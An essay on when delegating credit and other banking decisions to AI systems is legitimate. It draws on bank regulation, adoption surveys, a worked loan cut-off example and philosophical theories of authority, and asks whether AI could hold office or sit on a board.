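# AI and Decision Authority in Banking: When Delegation Is Legitimate

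## What authority in a bank is and how it is delegated

Most of a bank's work consists of decisions that commit other people's savings, such as whom to lend to, how much and at what price, and which payments to stop. Only some people in the bank may take these decisions. Institutional authority is the recognised right to take decisions that bind the institution, and it belongs to an office rather than a person. Banks distribute it by delegation, in which someone explicitly grants part of their authority to someone else, within stated limits, and can later withdraw it. The written terms of the grant, called its mandate, state which decisions the recipient may take, up to what amount and under which conditions.

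Banks have used software within this structure for decades, starting with statistical scores for credit and fraud long before generative AI. They now also use AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out steps towards a goal, including actions in other systems. Some of this software only makes recommendations for a person with authority to weigh, but some sends out a refusal or blocks a card before anyone at the bank has looked. Judging whether that can be proper requires understanding what authority in a bank consists of and how it is delegated.

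The sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of authority in *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920. He named three grounds on which people accept commands as rightful: tradition, the charisma of a leader, and belief in the legality of enacted rules. He called the third rational-legal authority. People obey the holder of an office because rules put her there, and they owe her obedience only within the area those rules assign to the office. She does not own the post, so she cannot sell it or leave it to her children, and she loses its powers when she leaves. A branch manager who retires on Friday cannot approve an overdraft on Monday, even though she may know more about the local builders than her successor ever will. Weber was describing what people believe to be rightful, but legitimacy here means actually having the right to decide.

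### From the licence to the loan officer

A bank's authority starts outside the bank. A public authority licenses the company to take deposits and can revoke the licence, and shareholders choose a board to direct the company. The board sets the risk appetite, which is the amount and kinds of loss the bank is prepared to risk, and managers turn it into numerical limits. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common guidance for bank supervisors, addresses these limits in its *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020). According to the text reproduced in *Credit Risk Appetite, Strategy and Credit Risk Limits*, a page in the online Open Risk Manual, limits should cascade down to every business line that bears credit risk, and the bank should set them for the whole loan book, for groups of similar loans and for single borrowers.

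A limit on lending does not specify who may lend, and some central banks regulate that in detail. Under the rules of the Saudi central bank, SAMA, the board or its sub-committee approves the overall structure of lending authority and explicitly delegates the power to approve credit by position in the hierarchy. Senior managers may then delegate parts of this power further down, within the terms they received. The Central Bank of the UAE (CBUAE) requires a designated committee to have authority over any credit that exposes the bank to one borrower for more than 5% of its Tier 1 capital (the core cushion against losses) or AED 1 billion, whichever is lower. The board must also adopt a formal delegation matrix for credits that do not need its approval. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2022) says the approval process should designate who has the final authority to approve a credit or change its terms.

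Banks delegate lending authority in levels. BNF Bank's *Management Committees* describes three levels of credit committee at the Maltese lender, each with its own sanctioning limit. When the members of a committee disagree, the loan goes up one level. In many banks, individual loan officers below the committees also have personal limits.

When the EBA consulted on its draft guidelines, banks complained that it presumed committees everywhere, although a trained officer with a personal limit can decide well alone. They also complained that a cap on the number of approvals would slow lending without making it safer. The EBA largely gave way. It does not require committees, leaves the division of powers to each bank, and replaced the cap on numbers with limits on size and on how long a delegation lasts. It also clarified that banks may use automated models, such as scorecards for small loans,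 in the decision process if they meet certain governance requirements.

Under the final EBA text, reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making*, a bank's framework should set out what each decision-maker may and may not decide, and do the same for any automated model used in credit decisions. Staff with delegated powers need training, expertise and seniority to match. Because a model cannot have seniority, the EBA puts the burden on the bank that deploys it. Open Risk Manual's *Creditworthiness Assessment Model* lists the bank's duties: to understand the model's method, data, assumptions and limitations, and to be able to trace and audit its inputs and outputs.

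### Judging, advising, deciding, answering

The chain of delegation separates four things that people tend to confuse when discussing AI. The first is the ability to judge, which is a skill. An analyst or a scoring model, for example, may estimate very well how likely a borrower is to default. The second is advice, which means giving that estimate to someone who has to weigh it. The third is taking the decision, which commits the bank. The fourth is accountability, which means having to explain the decision to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences.

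Banks routinely give different people different roles in a credit decision. The analyst who knows the file best often has no authority to approve the loan. The EBA guidelines allow for a head of risk to hold a veto over positive credit decisions, which is a power to stop a loan but not to grant one. Under the CBUAE rules, the board remains ultimately accountable for credit risk, whatever it has delegated to senior management.

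Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, divides finance work into five layers: retrieving, transforming, analysing, recommending and owning the decision. This division helps explain why being good at analysis does not give AI the right to approve loans. But "owning the decision" combines making it with answering for it, and the awkward case in banking is when software makes a decision that commits the bank and a manager who never saw the file has to explain why.

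### A €20,000 loan

Suppose a customer applies for a loan of €20,000. The bank's model puts the probability that she will default at 9%. The bank has a cut-off of 8%: it accepts applicants up to that figure and refuses those above it. Assume also that when a borrower defaults, the bank loses 45% of the loan and recovers the rest. The expected loss is the probability of default times the share lost times the amount:

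0.09 × 0.45 × €20,000 = €810

For an applicant exactly at the cut-off the same sum gives €720. She misses the loan by €90 of expected loss.

One way to derive the 8% is to calculate what the bank must earn on borrowers who repay to cover its losses on those who do not. The break-even income per repaid loan, after funding and running costs, is the expected loss divided by the probability of repayment.

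| Default probability | Expected loss | Break-even income | As share of the loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | €720 | €783 | 3.9% |
| 9% | €810 | €890 | 4.5% |
| 10% | €900 | €1,000 | 5.0% |

A cut-off of 8% therefore suits a bank that expects to earn about €783 on such a loan. If it earned €1,000, the break-even point would be 10%, and the same applicant with the same score would get the loan. A real bank would also count the cost of capital and the timing of repayments, which would change the figures but not the reasoning. Whoever chose 8% decided how much the bank wants to earn and how much loss it will tolerate, and so made much of the decision about this applicant before she applied.

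The model produced the 9%, and its builders also had choices to make. If the bank has a loan officer review the file, the officer is left with the power to override the model, which means deciding against its recommendation. How often officers do this depends a good deal on how the case reaches them.

None of this is objectionable in itself. If the credit committee debated the 8% cutoff, approved it for loans of this size and reviews it every year, the refusal carries out a decision made by people with authority. But if a data analyst picked 8% to hit a target approval rate, or nobody changed the default in the vendor's software, the bank has turned away everyone at 9% although no one entitled to make that choice ever made it. The customer gets the same letter in both cases. The second case is silent replacement, in which a machine output settles the outcome although nobody with authority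 has decided that it should.

### Inform, but not silently replace

AI should therefore inform decisions but not silently replace them. Gulzar Singh, a consultant on banking and technology, has argued for something close to this in undated columns for the trade magazine Retail Banker International. Singh says banks fix most outcomes before a case reaches a person, when they define thresholds, encode rules and design workflows. He dates this shift to well before AI, when credit thresholds replaced discretionary review and exception queues replaced escalation to a senior colleague. He thinks a bank should state which decisions it delegates, which need active human interpretation and which it will never fully automate, and should treat its thresholds as provisional.

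In another column for Retail Banker International, Singh describes banking as a system of delegated authority and legal accountability. He says judgement lies in parameter settings, escalation logic and override controls, which boards may understand poorly. A further piece in the same publication adds that customers need a way to have a person reconsider an automated decision. Singh gives no cases or figures, so his claim that reviews after an incident often find that every control was in order but nobody made the decision is a practitioner's impression. The claim about thresholds needs less evidence because the arithmetic of the €20,000 loan bears it out.

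Supervisors have begun to use similar language. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, published a consultation on non-binding practices, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The FSB gives a firm's board and senior management the pivotal role, and calls for clear responsibilities throughout the firm and human oversight that fits the risk and autonomy of each use. According to the Reuters report in TechCentral (2026), the proposed practices include limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain size.

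Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, expects senior managers to be personally accountable for AI systems, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA is also planning a framework for agents that explicitly covers "delegated authority". In a November 2026 speech, Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, spoke of a "new age of delegation". Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports his point that delegation has long carried the risk that the delegate pursues something other than what the principal wanted.

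People who agree on the principle can still disagree about what it permits. On the strict reading, AI may only advise, and a person takes every decision. On the permissive reading, AI may also decide, but only under delegation that is open, authorised and revocable. The Singapore bank DBS has published statements that lean towards each reading. *Responsible AI in banking* says that generative AI should complement human judgement, not replace it, with a human always in the loop. *Agentic AI is here* accepts autonomy, with escalation paths, audit trails and fallback mechanisms in place.

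Under the strict reading, the file of the applicant at 9% goes to an officer, who sees the score and decides for himself. Under the permissive reading, the system may refuse her without him, provided the credit committee has approved the cut-off for loans of this kind and can withdraw it.

The argument for the strict reading is that nobody who sets a rule in advance can foresee everything. An applicant may be starting a better-paid job next month, and a cut-off cannot take that into account. The argument against it is cost. At the cut-off, the bank needs only €783 per repaid loan to break even, which does not pay for many hours of an experienced officer's time. If a bank insists on a human decision it cannot afford, the officer will probably sign without considering the case. Officers have also always worked under rules that others set, and an officer whose mandate requires him to refuse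 applicants above 8% would refuse that applicant too. The disagreement is about whether openly setting the rule counts as deciding the case.

Most of the guidance supports the permissive reading. The EBA allows automated models for small loans, and the FSB's proposal to require human approval above a threshold accepts that some actions below it will go ahead without approval. Singh's view is also consistent with this reading, since he wants delegation stated, not abolished. Data protection law sets its own limits. The strict reading also has a weakness that its defenders tend to overlook. A bank can satisfy it on paper by putting an officer's name under every refusal, even though the 8% cut-off that drives the refusals is still the vendor's default setting and the officer's involvement does not authorise it.

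### How far banks have gone

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, covered 118 firms, of which 75% used AI, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Sisodia notes that 55% of the reported uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous.

The two authorities published the successor to their 2024 survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Of 196 firms, 86% used AI, though Legal 500 cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions had changed since 2024. Among the 105 firms that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. This figure is not comparable to the 2% from 2024,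 which was a share of AI uses rather than of firms. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned deployments.

Adoption figures from elsewhere vary widely. In a Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey cited by TechCentral, 52% of financial-sector respondents reported adopting agents, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. In Hong Kong, only 13% of institutions used agents and another 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* (2026). The spread from 13% to 80% is probably due partly to who answered and what each firm calls an agent.

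A bigger problem with taking reassurance from the low autonomy figures is that they measure who takes the last step. If an officer signs each refusal that the 8% cut-off produces, the bank could report the whole arrangement as decision support, and the figures would not show who chose the 8%. The figures do show how well firms know the systems they rely on. Lewis Silkin reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI they had built themselves, and 24% for AI they had bought. Bought systems made up 53% of those that firms rated as highly material.

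## Whether deciding better gives a right to decide

Suppose the model that put the applicant's risk of default at 9% predicts defaults better than any loan officer in the bank. How often models predict better than officers is an empirical question, but even if a model always did, it would not follow that the model should decide, or that officers should not overrule it, because people are often good at decisions that are not theirs to make. Philosophers have mainly studied governments when asking whether deciding better gives a right to decide, and their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a bank.

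### Reasons to believe and reasons to act

A theoretical authority gives people reasons to believe something, while a practical authority gives them reasons to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), revised in 2025, uses a doctor's diagnosis as its example of theoretical authority. A legislature that sets a speed limit of 55 mph exercises practical authority. Drivers then have a new duty, even if they think 60 would be just as safe. Most theorists call such a reason content-independent, meaning it depends on who issued the directive, not on the merits of what it requires.

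On its own, a default model provides reasons only for belief. If it gives an applicant a 9% risk of default, that is a reason to think that about nine in a hundred applicants like her will default. It becomes a reason to refuse her only once someone has set a cut-off and told staff to apply it. Anyone who thinks better prediction brings a right to decide therefore needs a further premise to explain why reliability about facts gives authority over what people do.

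### Raz's service conception

The best-known candidate comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who in *The Problem of Authority* (2006) returned to a theory he had developed in the 1980s. Raz asked why anyone ought to subject their will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that a legitimate authority serves the people under it by helping them do what they already have reason to do. Suppose the credit committee tells a loan officer to follow the model on all loans up to €20,000.

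Raz's dependence thesis holds that a directive should rest on reasons that already apply to the people who receive it. The officer already has reasons not to lend depositors' money to people who will not repay it, to lend to those who will, and to treat similar applicants alike. A default model bears on the first two reasons but may do nothing for the third. In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, the Canadian legal scholar Hugo Cyr applied Raz's theses to software that supports official decisions and found several ways it could fail to meet this condition. For example, programmers may code the wrong rule, or the system may learn from biased data or pick up a coincidental correlation. Cyr also asks what the system's builders trained it to optimise. If a vendor trained a credit model to maximise fee income, which is not one of the officer's reasons, the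 model might favour customers who always pay late and always pay the penalty.

Raz's pre-emption thesis holds that a directive replaces the reasons behind it. The committee's instruction gives the officer a reason to follow it and a second-order reason not to act on the considerations the committee has already weighed. Suppose he has interviewed the applicant and puts her probability of default at 6%. If he treats the model's 9% as evidence and gives both estimates equal weight, he arrives at 7.5%, which is below the 8% cut-off, and approves the loan. The average would exceed the cut-off only if he gave the model more than two-thirds of the weight. If he treats the instruction as pre-emptive, his own 6% does not count and he refuses the loan.

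*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) illustrates the idea with a yacht club board that bans inflatable water toys from the marina. Ideally, the board has already weighed the benefits and risks, so a member who weighs them again and treats the ban as just one more consideration misses the point of having a board.

But pre-emption has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a manager's instruction, which excludes an employee's view that another task would be more efficient, but not the objection that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the loan officer may not set the score aside because he liked the applicant. But if the file shows her monthly income as €340 and her payslip shows €3,400, the committee never weighed that, and he should not refuse her because of a typing error. Critics reply that nobody can tell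 whether a case is exceptional without doing the thinking that the rule was meant to spare them. Raz answers that people should depart from a rule only in clear cases, which they can recognise without deliberating afresh each time. This would let the officer act on the missing zero but not on a hunch about character.

The account so far describes how authority works but does not show that anyone has it. To show that, Raz relies on the normal justification thesis. It holds that the normal way to show that one person has authority over another is to show that the second will probably comply better with the reasons that apply to him by accepting the first's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly. If the model predicts better than the officer, and prediction is most of what matters in a small loan, the committee's instruction passes this test.

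Raz's thesis applies case by case, which makes it hard for a bank to use. Suppose a model performs better than a trainee but worse than a colleague who has lent to fishing businesses for thirty years. The model's instruction then binds the trainee but, as far as prediction goes, leaves the veteran free. Banks instead attach authority to offices, so a branch manager loses hers when she retires, even though she is as skilled as before. Raz can narrow this gap because he counts the ability to secure coordination as a major source of legitimacy. The veteran also has reason to want the bank to treat similar applicants alike and keep its total lending within limits, so he may have to comply even where he is the better judge. In that case, his duty rests on the value of a common rule and depends little on the model's accuracy.

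Raz adds an independence condition, under which some matters are better decided by oneself than decided correctly. A friend with better taste might choose a better present for someone's mother, but it may matter more that her child chooses it. Cyr extends this to public decisions, where it can matter that a community makes the decision itself, or that a responsible moral agent makes it after taking its meaning seriously. He adds that people, not the nature of an issue, determine whether it belongs to this class. The condition does little to support a loan officer's claim to decide for himself. He is lending other people's money as part of his job, and his interest in using his own judgement hardly outweighs their interest in getting it back. A bank might still decide that a person should make the decision to repossess a family's home, however accurate the AI is.

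Raz's theory can therefore justify telling the officer to follow the model, but the authority it justifies belongs to the committee. The committee issued the directive and can withdraw it at any time, and the officer answers to the committee if he ignores it. The model's accuracy is the committee's evidence that the directive is a good one.

### An applicant takes no orders

The customer's relation to the bank is different, because the bank does not command her to do anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three concepts of political authority: being justified in issuing and enforcing rules, having the power to impose duties, and having a right to rule that subjects must respect. A bank that refuses her a loan is not exercising authority in any of these senses.

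The broader notion of a normative power comes closer. This is an ability to change one's own or other people's rights and duties by following some procedure, as people do when they make a promise or give permission. A bank uses such a power when it approves a loan, because it binds itself to pay out and, with the customer's signature, binds her to repay. Refusing the loan leaves her rights and duties unchanged but limits what she can do, such as buy the van she needs for work.

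*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) defines power as the ability to unilaterally make decisions that affect other people's interests, which includes refusing them something. The paper applies this definition to those who design and deploy automated decision systems as well as to those who use them. On this definition, the bank needs a justification for refusing the applicant even though she owes it no obedience. Raz's theory helps with whether the officer should follow the model, but we need a theory of power over people who are under no orders to decide whether the bank may treat her this way.

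Raz's thesis might extend to a customer who is refused a loan, since the refusal might do her good if she would otherwise have defaulted and ruined her credit record. An example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall shows the difficulty. A financial adviser gives instructions to a client, who would do better by following them than by investing on her own judgement. The adviser seems to satisfy the normal justification thesis, yet it would be strange to say that the adviser may demand the client's compliance or call her to account for ignoring the instructions. Raz replied that a duty to follow someone's directives need not give that person a right to demand it. He could also say that the adviser's instructions are conditional on the client wanting to get richer, or that how to run her financial life is hers to decide. These replies defend the theory but make it harder to use on behalf of lenders,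 since they put a customer's finances outside the adviser's authority. A bank that refuses a loan for the customer's own good is at most in the adviser's position, and it is entitled to refuse because the money is in its charge.

### Experts and bosses

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the political philosopher David Estlund warned against sliding from "expert" to "boss". A person may be right about what others should do, but they can still ask what puts her in charge of them. Estlund accepted that some people know more about politics than others, but he objected to giving them more power because the justification has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably suspect any proposed group of experts of biases that nobody has yet identified. The same suspicion also applies to a credit model trained on a bank's past decisions, because the model's accuracy score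 may not show the gaps and prejudices in those decisions.

The legal philosopher Kenneth Himma argues against Raz's thesis in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me* (2007). He considers a patient whose doctor knows far more about health than she does. She can benefit from that knowledge by giving the doctor's opinion great weight while still judging for herself, so the doctor's superior knowledge does not justify pre-emption. Himma admits an exception when the gap in competence is so large that second-guessing destroys the benefit and the patient does better to defer completely. A lending officer whose adjustments to the score are mostly noise should likewise defer completely. Himma's objection therefore does not settle how much officers should defer, because that depends on how good their corrections are.

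His next argument holds however large the gap is. Suppose someone always knows what morality requires and always directs exactly that. People ought to do what she directs, but only because morality already requires it, and her perfect record gives her no right to punish anyone for disobeying her. Similarly, if a credit model never erred about who would repay, the bank would have every reason to lend to the people it picks out, but only because they will repay. The model's accuracy would give it no right to make the bank lend.

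Himma then compares two imaginary countries. In Coercia the officials are infallible about what people ought to do, but they despise their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. In Consentia the officials are no wiser than anyone else, but the citizens elect them and can remove them, and the officials consult before they decide. If better judgement were enough for legitimacy, Coercia would be legitimate, and the thesis would give no reason to think Consentia is. Most readers will think Consentia is the legitimate one.

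The example is loaded, because some of its force comes from the officials' racism. A Coercia with courteous officials who still never listened would be a harder case. Himma also argues against the claim that the normal justification thesis is sufficient for legitimacy, but Placani notes that Raz did not think his conditions were always sufficient. And Himma's main concern is punishment, while a bank that turns down an applicant does not imprison her. His point about grievances still applies to lending. Even if a lender were always right, its customers could reasonably want it to take their questions.

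In a later book, *The Nature of Authority* (2024), Himma went further and argued that authoritative directives can come only from personal, rationally competent beings who act under a claim of right. On that account, a credit model has no authority at all, so the question of whether its authority is legitimate does not arise.

### Knowing that the model is better

Raz requires that people be able to find out whether an authority meets his conditions, because otherwise those who obey the right authority do so by luck. Placani argues that this requirement is harder to meet than it looks. Showing that someone would do better by following an authority gives him a reason to act as if it were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. A person may also be unable to compare the value of getting things right with the value of deciding for himself, and Raz concedes that it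 may then be undetermined whether that person is subject to the authority. Finally, Raz says little about what counts as the "right reason" that authorities are supposed to help people follow, so it is hard to check whether they do.

Lending partly avoids this problem because banks record defaults and can compare last year's predictions with this year's missed payments. An officer can also know that a model has a good record without understanding how it works, just as he can trust a thermometer without knowing any physics. But the bank only observes repayment by people who got a loan. If it refuses everyone with a predicted default risk above 8%, it never learns how many of them would have repaid, so it has the least evidence of the model's accuracy for the applicants the model refuses. The officer also has to consider more than default, including whether the bank treats applicants fairly,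 and nobody keeps comparable records of that.

Placani reports another difficulty, which affects how a bank should organise the work. Under Raz's conditions, people should keep assessing whether the authority improves their decisions, but under the pre-emption thesis they should not act on the reasons they would need for that assessment. An individual who tries to do both at once will probably do neither well. A bank can split the tasks, so that the officer follows the model when deciding applications and a separate team tests the model every quarter and reports to the committee. The officer then relies on the committee's knowledge, so the arrangement is only as good as that knowledge. This is a concern because few firms in the 2026 British survey relied on deep technical understanding of AI they had bought.

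### The people wrongly refused

Someone who cares about results will find much of this overly fussy. Suppose that 10,000 people apply for a €20,000 loan and 9,200 of them would repay it. Officers wrongly refuse 15% of the good borrowers, which is 1,380 people. The model wrongly refuses 10%, or 920, and approves no more defaulters than the officers do. By keeping the decision with the officers, the bank denies loans worth €9.2 million to 460 more people who would have repaid them. Some of them will go to a more expensive lender, and others will go without what they wanted the loan for.

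The bank would have to tell them that it could have seen they would repay, but did not use the better method of checking because that method lacked the authority to decide. The officers' authority means little to them in any case. They did not elect the credit committee and cannot vote it out, so nothing in their dealings with the bank resembles Consentia. The obvious reason for banks to give authority to offices is that doing so tends to produce sound lending. If results justify the officers' authority, consistency seems to require transferring it when something else produces better results. Several political philosophers hold a general version of this view, on which power is legitimate if it achieves the right ends and no feasible alternative would do better.

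This is a powerful argument for using the model, but a much weaker argument that the model's accuracy confers authority, because the bank can get the same benefit without accepting that accuracy does so. The committee can read the figures, approve the model for these loans and instruct the officers to follow it. The 460 people then get their loans, and the people authorised to make the decision have made it. If the committee sees the figures and does nothing, it uses its authority badly, and the people it harms have a serious complaint against it.

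The example also leaves out a choice by holding the number of defaults fixed. If the bank raised its cut-off from 8% to 10%, it would lend to more people who repay and also to more who default. A better predictor would give more accurate estimates of both increases, but it would not determine how many more defaults are worth accepting to reach a given number of good borrowers. The dispute was over who has the right to decide that.

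A better arrangement may already be running without authority. Stone and Mittelstadt discuss the murder laws of apartheid South Africa. The regime was illegitimate, but preventing murder was reason enough for it to enforce those laws, and its illegitimacy was still a wrong to be put right. By the same reasoning, an analyst who discovers that an unapproved cut-off is sparing hundreds of people a mistaken refusal might be right to leave it in place until the committee next meets, but the committee would still need to decide whether to keep it.

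### What legitimacy is not

Stone and Mittelstadt found that writers on automated decisions often miss this distinction. Some treat legitimacy as public acceptance. Acceptance may be useful to measure, since a system that people reject will not last, but people's beliefs can be wrong. Wells Fargo and Enron had good reputations until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt think the public is especially likely to misjudge automated systems because people stop questioning what they use every day, calculations look objective, and companies keep the details secret.

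Stone and Mittelstadt argue that deciding better does not give a right to decide, unlike writers who base legitimacy on fairness, accuracy, efficiency or expertise. In their example, you are an excellent investor who cares about a friend, and the friend spends impulsively and is drawn to risky bets. You would manage your friend's finances better, but you have no right to manage them. They also warn that a critic who calls a system illegitimate because it is inaccurate implies that its owners could make it legitimate by improving it. If a vendor halves a model's error rate but keeps its own default cut-off, the bank's customers get better predictions, and still nobody entitled to choose the cut-off has chosen it.

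To keep these matters apart, Stone and Mittelstadt borrow a scheme from the philosopher Seth Lazar. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), Lazar considers the power that algorithms exercise when they mediate relations between people, mostly on online platforms. He argues that this power can be proper if it serves justified ends, follows legitimate procedures and lies with those who have the authority to use it. For the €20,000 loan, one can ask what the bank uses the cut-off for, such as protecting deposits or hitting a sales target, and how it applies the cut-off, including whether its data are correct and whether the applicant can object. One can also ask who chose 8%, which good answers about purpose and procedure do not settle.

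The separation can be disputed. Raz would point out that independence matters a great deal in decisions about a friend's finances, and someone who judges authority by results could reply that the example shows nothing more than that. But the separation fits institutions well, because they already treat a competent decision by the wrong person as a defect. A loan officer who approves a loan above her limit breaches her mandate even if the borrower repays it in full.

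### Consent, public reason and democracy

If accuracy cannot supply the entitlement, something else has to, and Stone and Mittelstadt test three theories that philosophers have developed for the state.

Applying to a bank might count as consent to automated scoring, but only if that consent is informed and voluntary. Applicants often do not know that a model will score them, and many may not understand an explanation of how it does so. If every lender uses automated scoring, an applicant who dislikes it has nowhere else to go. Poor people have the fewest alternatives, so consent would be least valid for those with the most to lose. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can legitimate minor uses at best.

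Public reason is John Rawls's idea that power is legitimate when those who hold it follow a constitution whose essentials no reasonable person would reject. Rawls meant it for basic rights and the structure of government, where agreement is at least conceivable. A lender has to settle smaller matters, such as how many good borrowers it may refuse to avoid one default. Reasonable people will answer differently, depending on how they weigh the harm of a refusal against the danger to deposits. Equality and the rule of law exclude some cut-offs, such as a higher bar for one ethnic group, but they do not determine whether a cut-off should be 8% or 10%. Stone and Mittelstadt name credit scoring among the areas where the people affected are too varied to share enough premises.

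Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, which gives everyone equal influence and so removes the inequality between those who decide and those who live with the decision. If David Rondel is right in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority, democratic authorisation has a merit that Raz's theory lacks. It still fits automated systems poorly. Millions of applicants cannot vote on a scoring model, though Stone and Mittelstadt reply that voters can hold elected representatives to account, and that legislatures and regulators already exist. Most voters also lack the expertise to judge a model, but they point out that parliaments license insurers and forbid certain kinds of discrimination without anyone expecting them to set each premium. Finally, rich people have more influence over legislation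 than poor people do, and Stone and Mittelstadt accept that real democracies confer legitimacy only in degrees.

This answer suits banks, which already operate under licences and lending laws. Stone and Mittelstadt assume that powers the state has already legitimated need no further justification, and they say this may apply to firms setting the conditions of a loan. Automation needs a new justification when it changes who holds the power or what the power is. Their example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether defendants will reoffend. When courts began to use it before trial, its maker Northpointe gained influence over detention that had belonged to the state. A vendor gains similar influence when its default setting becomes a bank's cut-off. The bank's licence entitles it to decide whom it lends to, and the bank delegates that entitlement to its committee and, through it, to the officer.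 The entitlement does not extend to the vendor's product team unless someone in that chain reviews the 8% and adopts it.

### Rule by algorithm

A separate objection concerns opacity. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's worry about rule by experts to public decisions that rely on algorithms. He assumed that a legitimate public procedure needs more than good results, because the people under it must also be able to take part in it and understand it. Complex algorithms make participation and understanding harder, since even their operators may be unable to follow the reasoning. The threat to legitimacy grows as officials rely on these algorithms more, and their accuracy adds to it by making them harder to give up. Danaher doubted that either resisting such systems or accommodating them, for example by keeping people involved, would work without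 sacrificing other things people value.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity can undermine legitimacy, but only by leading a government to breach its obligations to the public or violate the public's rights. The paper adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such obligations in the relevant sense, so the standards people use for human rulers apply to them with less force. Opponents of rule by algorithm would then need a new basis for their objection.

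The reply's main claim is persuasive in banking, where human judgement is often opaque too. The veteran who lends to fishing businesses may be unable to say why one skipper worries him. An opaque model that decides which new customers get a welcome call first wrongs nobody. The same kind of model becomes objectionable in credit decisions when it prevents the bank from giving applicants the reasons it owes them, or from discovering that the model read €3,400 as €340. The point that algorithms have no obligations has less force here than in an imagined state governed by software alone, because the bank using the model does have obligations. It took the deposits, signed the contracts and holds the licence, and it owes the applicant the same duties whether or not its staff can explain the 9%.

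## Whether an AI system can hold an office

A bank's duties to an applicant stay with the bank because its software has no duties. That would change if the bank could appoint the software to an office that carries duties, such as branch manager. The software would then have the manager's lending limit, place in the chain of delegation and obligation to explain a refusal. Whether a bank can do this depends on what an office requires of its holder besides skill.

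### What an office requires

A new branch manager has legal capacity, which means she can acquire rights and duties and change them by her own acts, for instance by signing an employment contract. Someone entitled to fill the post appoints her, and she accepts. From then on she owes the bank loyalty and care. Her superiors can ask her to account for a loan, and if her answer is bad enough they can discipline her, sue her or remove her.

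An AI system can meet some of these requirements. A board can pass a resolution that names the system and gives it a mandate up to €20,000. Removing the system is easier than removing a manager because no notice is required. The system can also produce an account of a decision. A current language model will write a more fluent account than most loan officers, but that account may not match what produced the decision.

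An AI system cannot owe anyone a duty, because only persons have legal duties and software is not a person in law. When the UK Supreme Court decided in 2023 that a machine called DABUS could not be named as the inventor on a patent, nobody in the case argued that it was a person. Sanctions don't work on an AI system either, because it has no salary, savings or career to lose. Its developer can retrain it after a bad decision, but retraining corrects the system without penalizing it.

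Legislators could change the law to give AI systems legal personality. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" who would be liable for the damage they cause. The Commission never proposed it, and by 2020 the Parliament had turned against the idea. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against personhood for AI. Because legislatures can grant or refuse legal personality, present law cannot settle whether an AI system ought to be able to hold an office.

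### Why directors must be human

Company law is most explicit about who can sit on a board. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. Germany's Stock Corporation Act has the same rule for both the management board and the supervisory board. It also requires full legal capacity, and it bars people from the management board for five years after a conviction for certain offences, such as fraud in an insolvency. British law is looser, since the Companies Act 2006 requires at least one director to be a natural person but allows the others to be companies. Parliament passed a general ban on corporate directors in 2015, but successive governments did not bring it into force for years. Even where companies can be directors, an AI system cannot, because software, unlike a company, is not a legal person.

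Legislators did not write these rules with machines in mind. The Delaware and German rules also exclude companies, so in practice every board member is a human whom a court can order to pay money or bar from holding such a post again.

Banks must also show that their directors are fit for the job. Under the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, directors need good repute, adequate knowledge and experience, enough time, and the independence of mind to challenge senior managers. Britain's FCA looks at honesty, competence and financial soundness. An AI system would have enough time, and a supervisor could test its knowledge. Repute and financial soundness are harder to establish, because they depend on a candidate's record outside the job, which might include bankruptcy or lying to a previous employer. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) quotes Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, which administers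 around 30,000 board meetings a year, as saying that nobody can vouch for a bot as fit and proper.

Published records of how a model behaved in thousands of earlier deployments would be good evidence of its reliability, and a developer might argue that they are better than a reference letter. But supervisors also use fitness tests to keep people who have misbehaved out of the industry, and banning one model does not stop its vendor from selling the next version under another name.

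### Taking advice and giving up the decision

Human directors could remain in office but let an AI system make their decisions. In Britain, section 173 of the Companies Act forbids this by requiring directors to exercise independent judgement. Lord Goldsmith told the House of Lords in 2006 that directors may rely on the advice and work of others as long as the final judgement is their own. A director may therefore read an AI system's analysis of a takeover, find it convincing and vote accordingly. But if she has decided beforehand to vote however the system recommends, she breaches her duty, even if every recommendation is excellent.

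The section has an exception for directors who act as the company's constitution authorises. Shareholders might try to use it by writing the system's role into the articles of association. The bank would still have to persuade its supervisor that directors who follow the system under the articles can challenge others.

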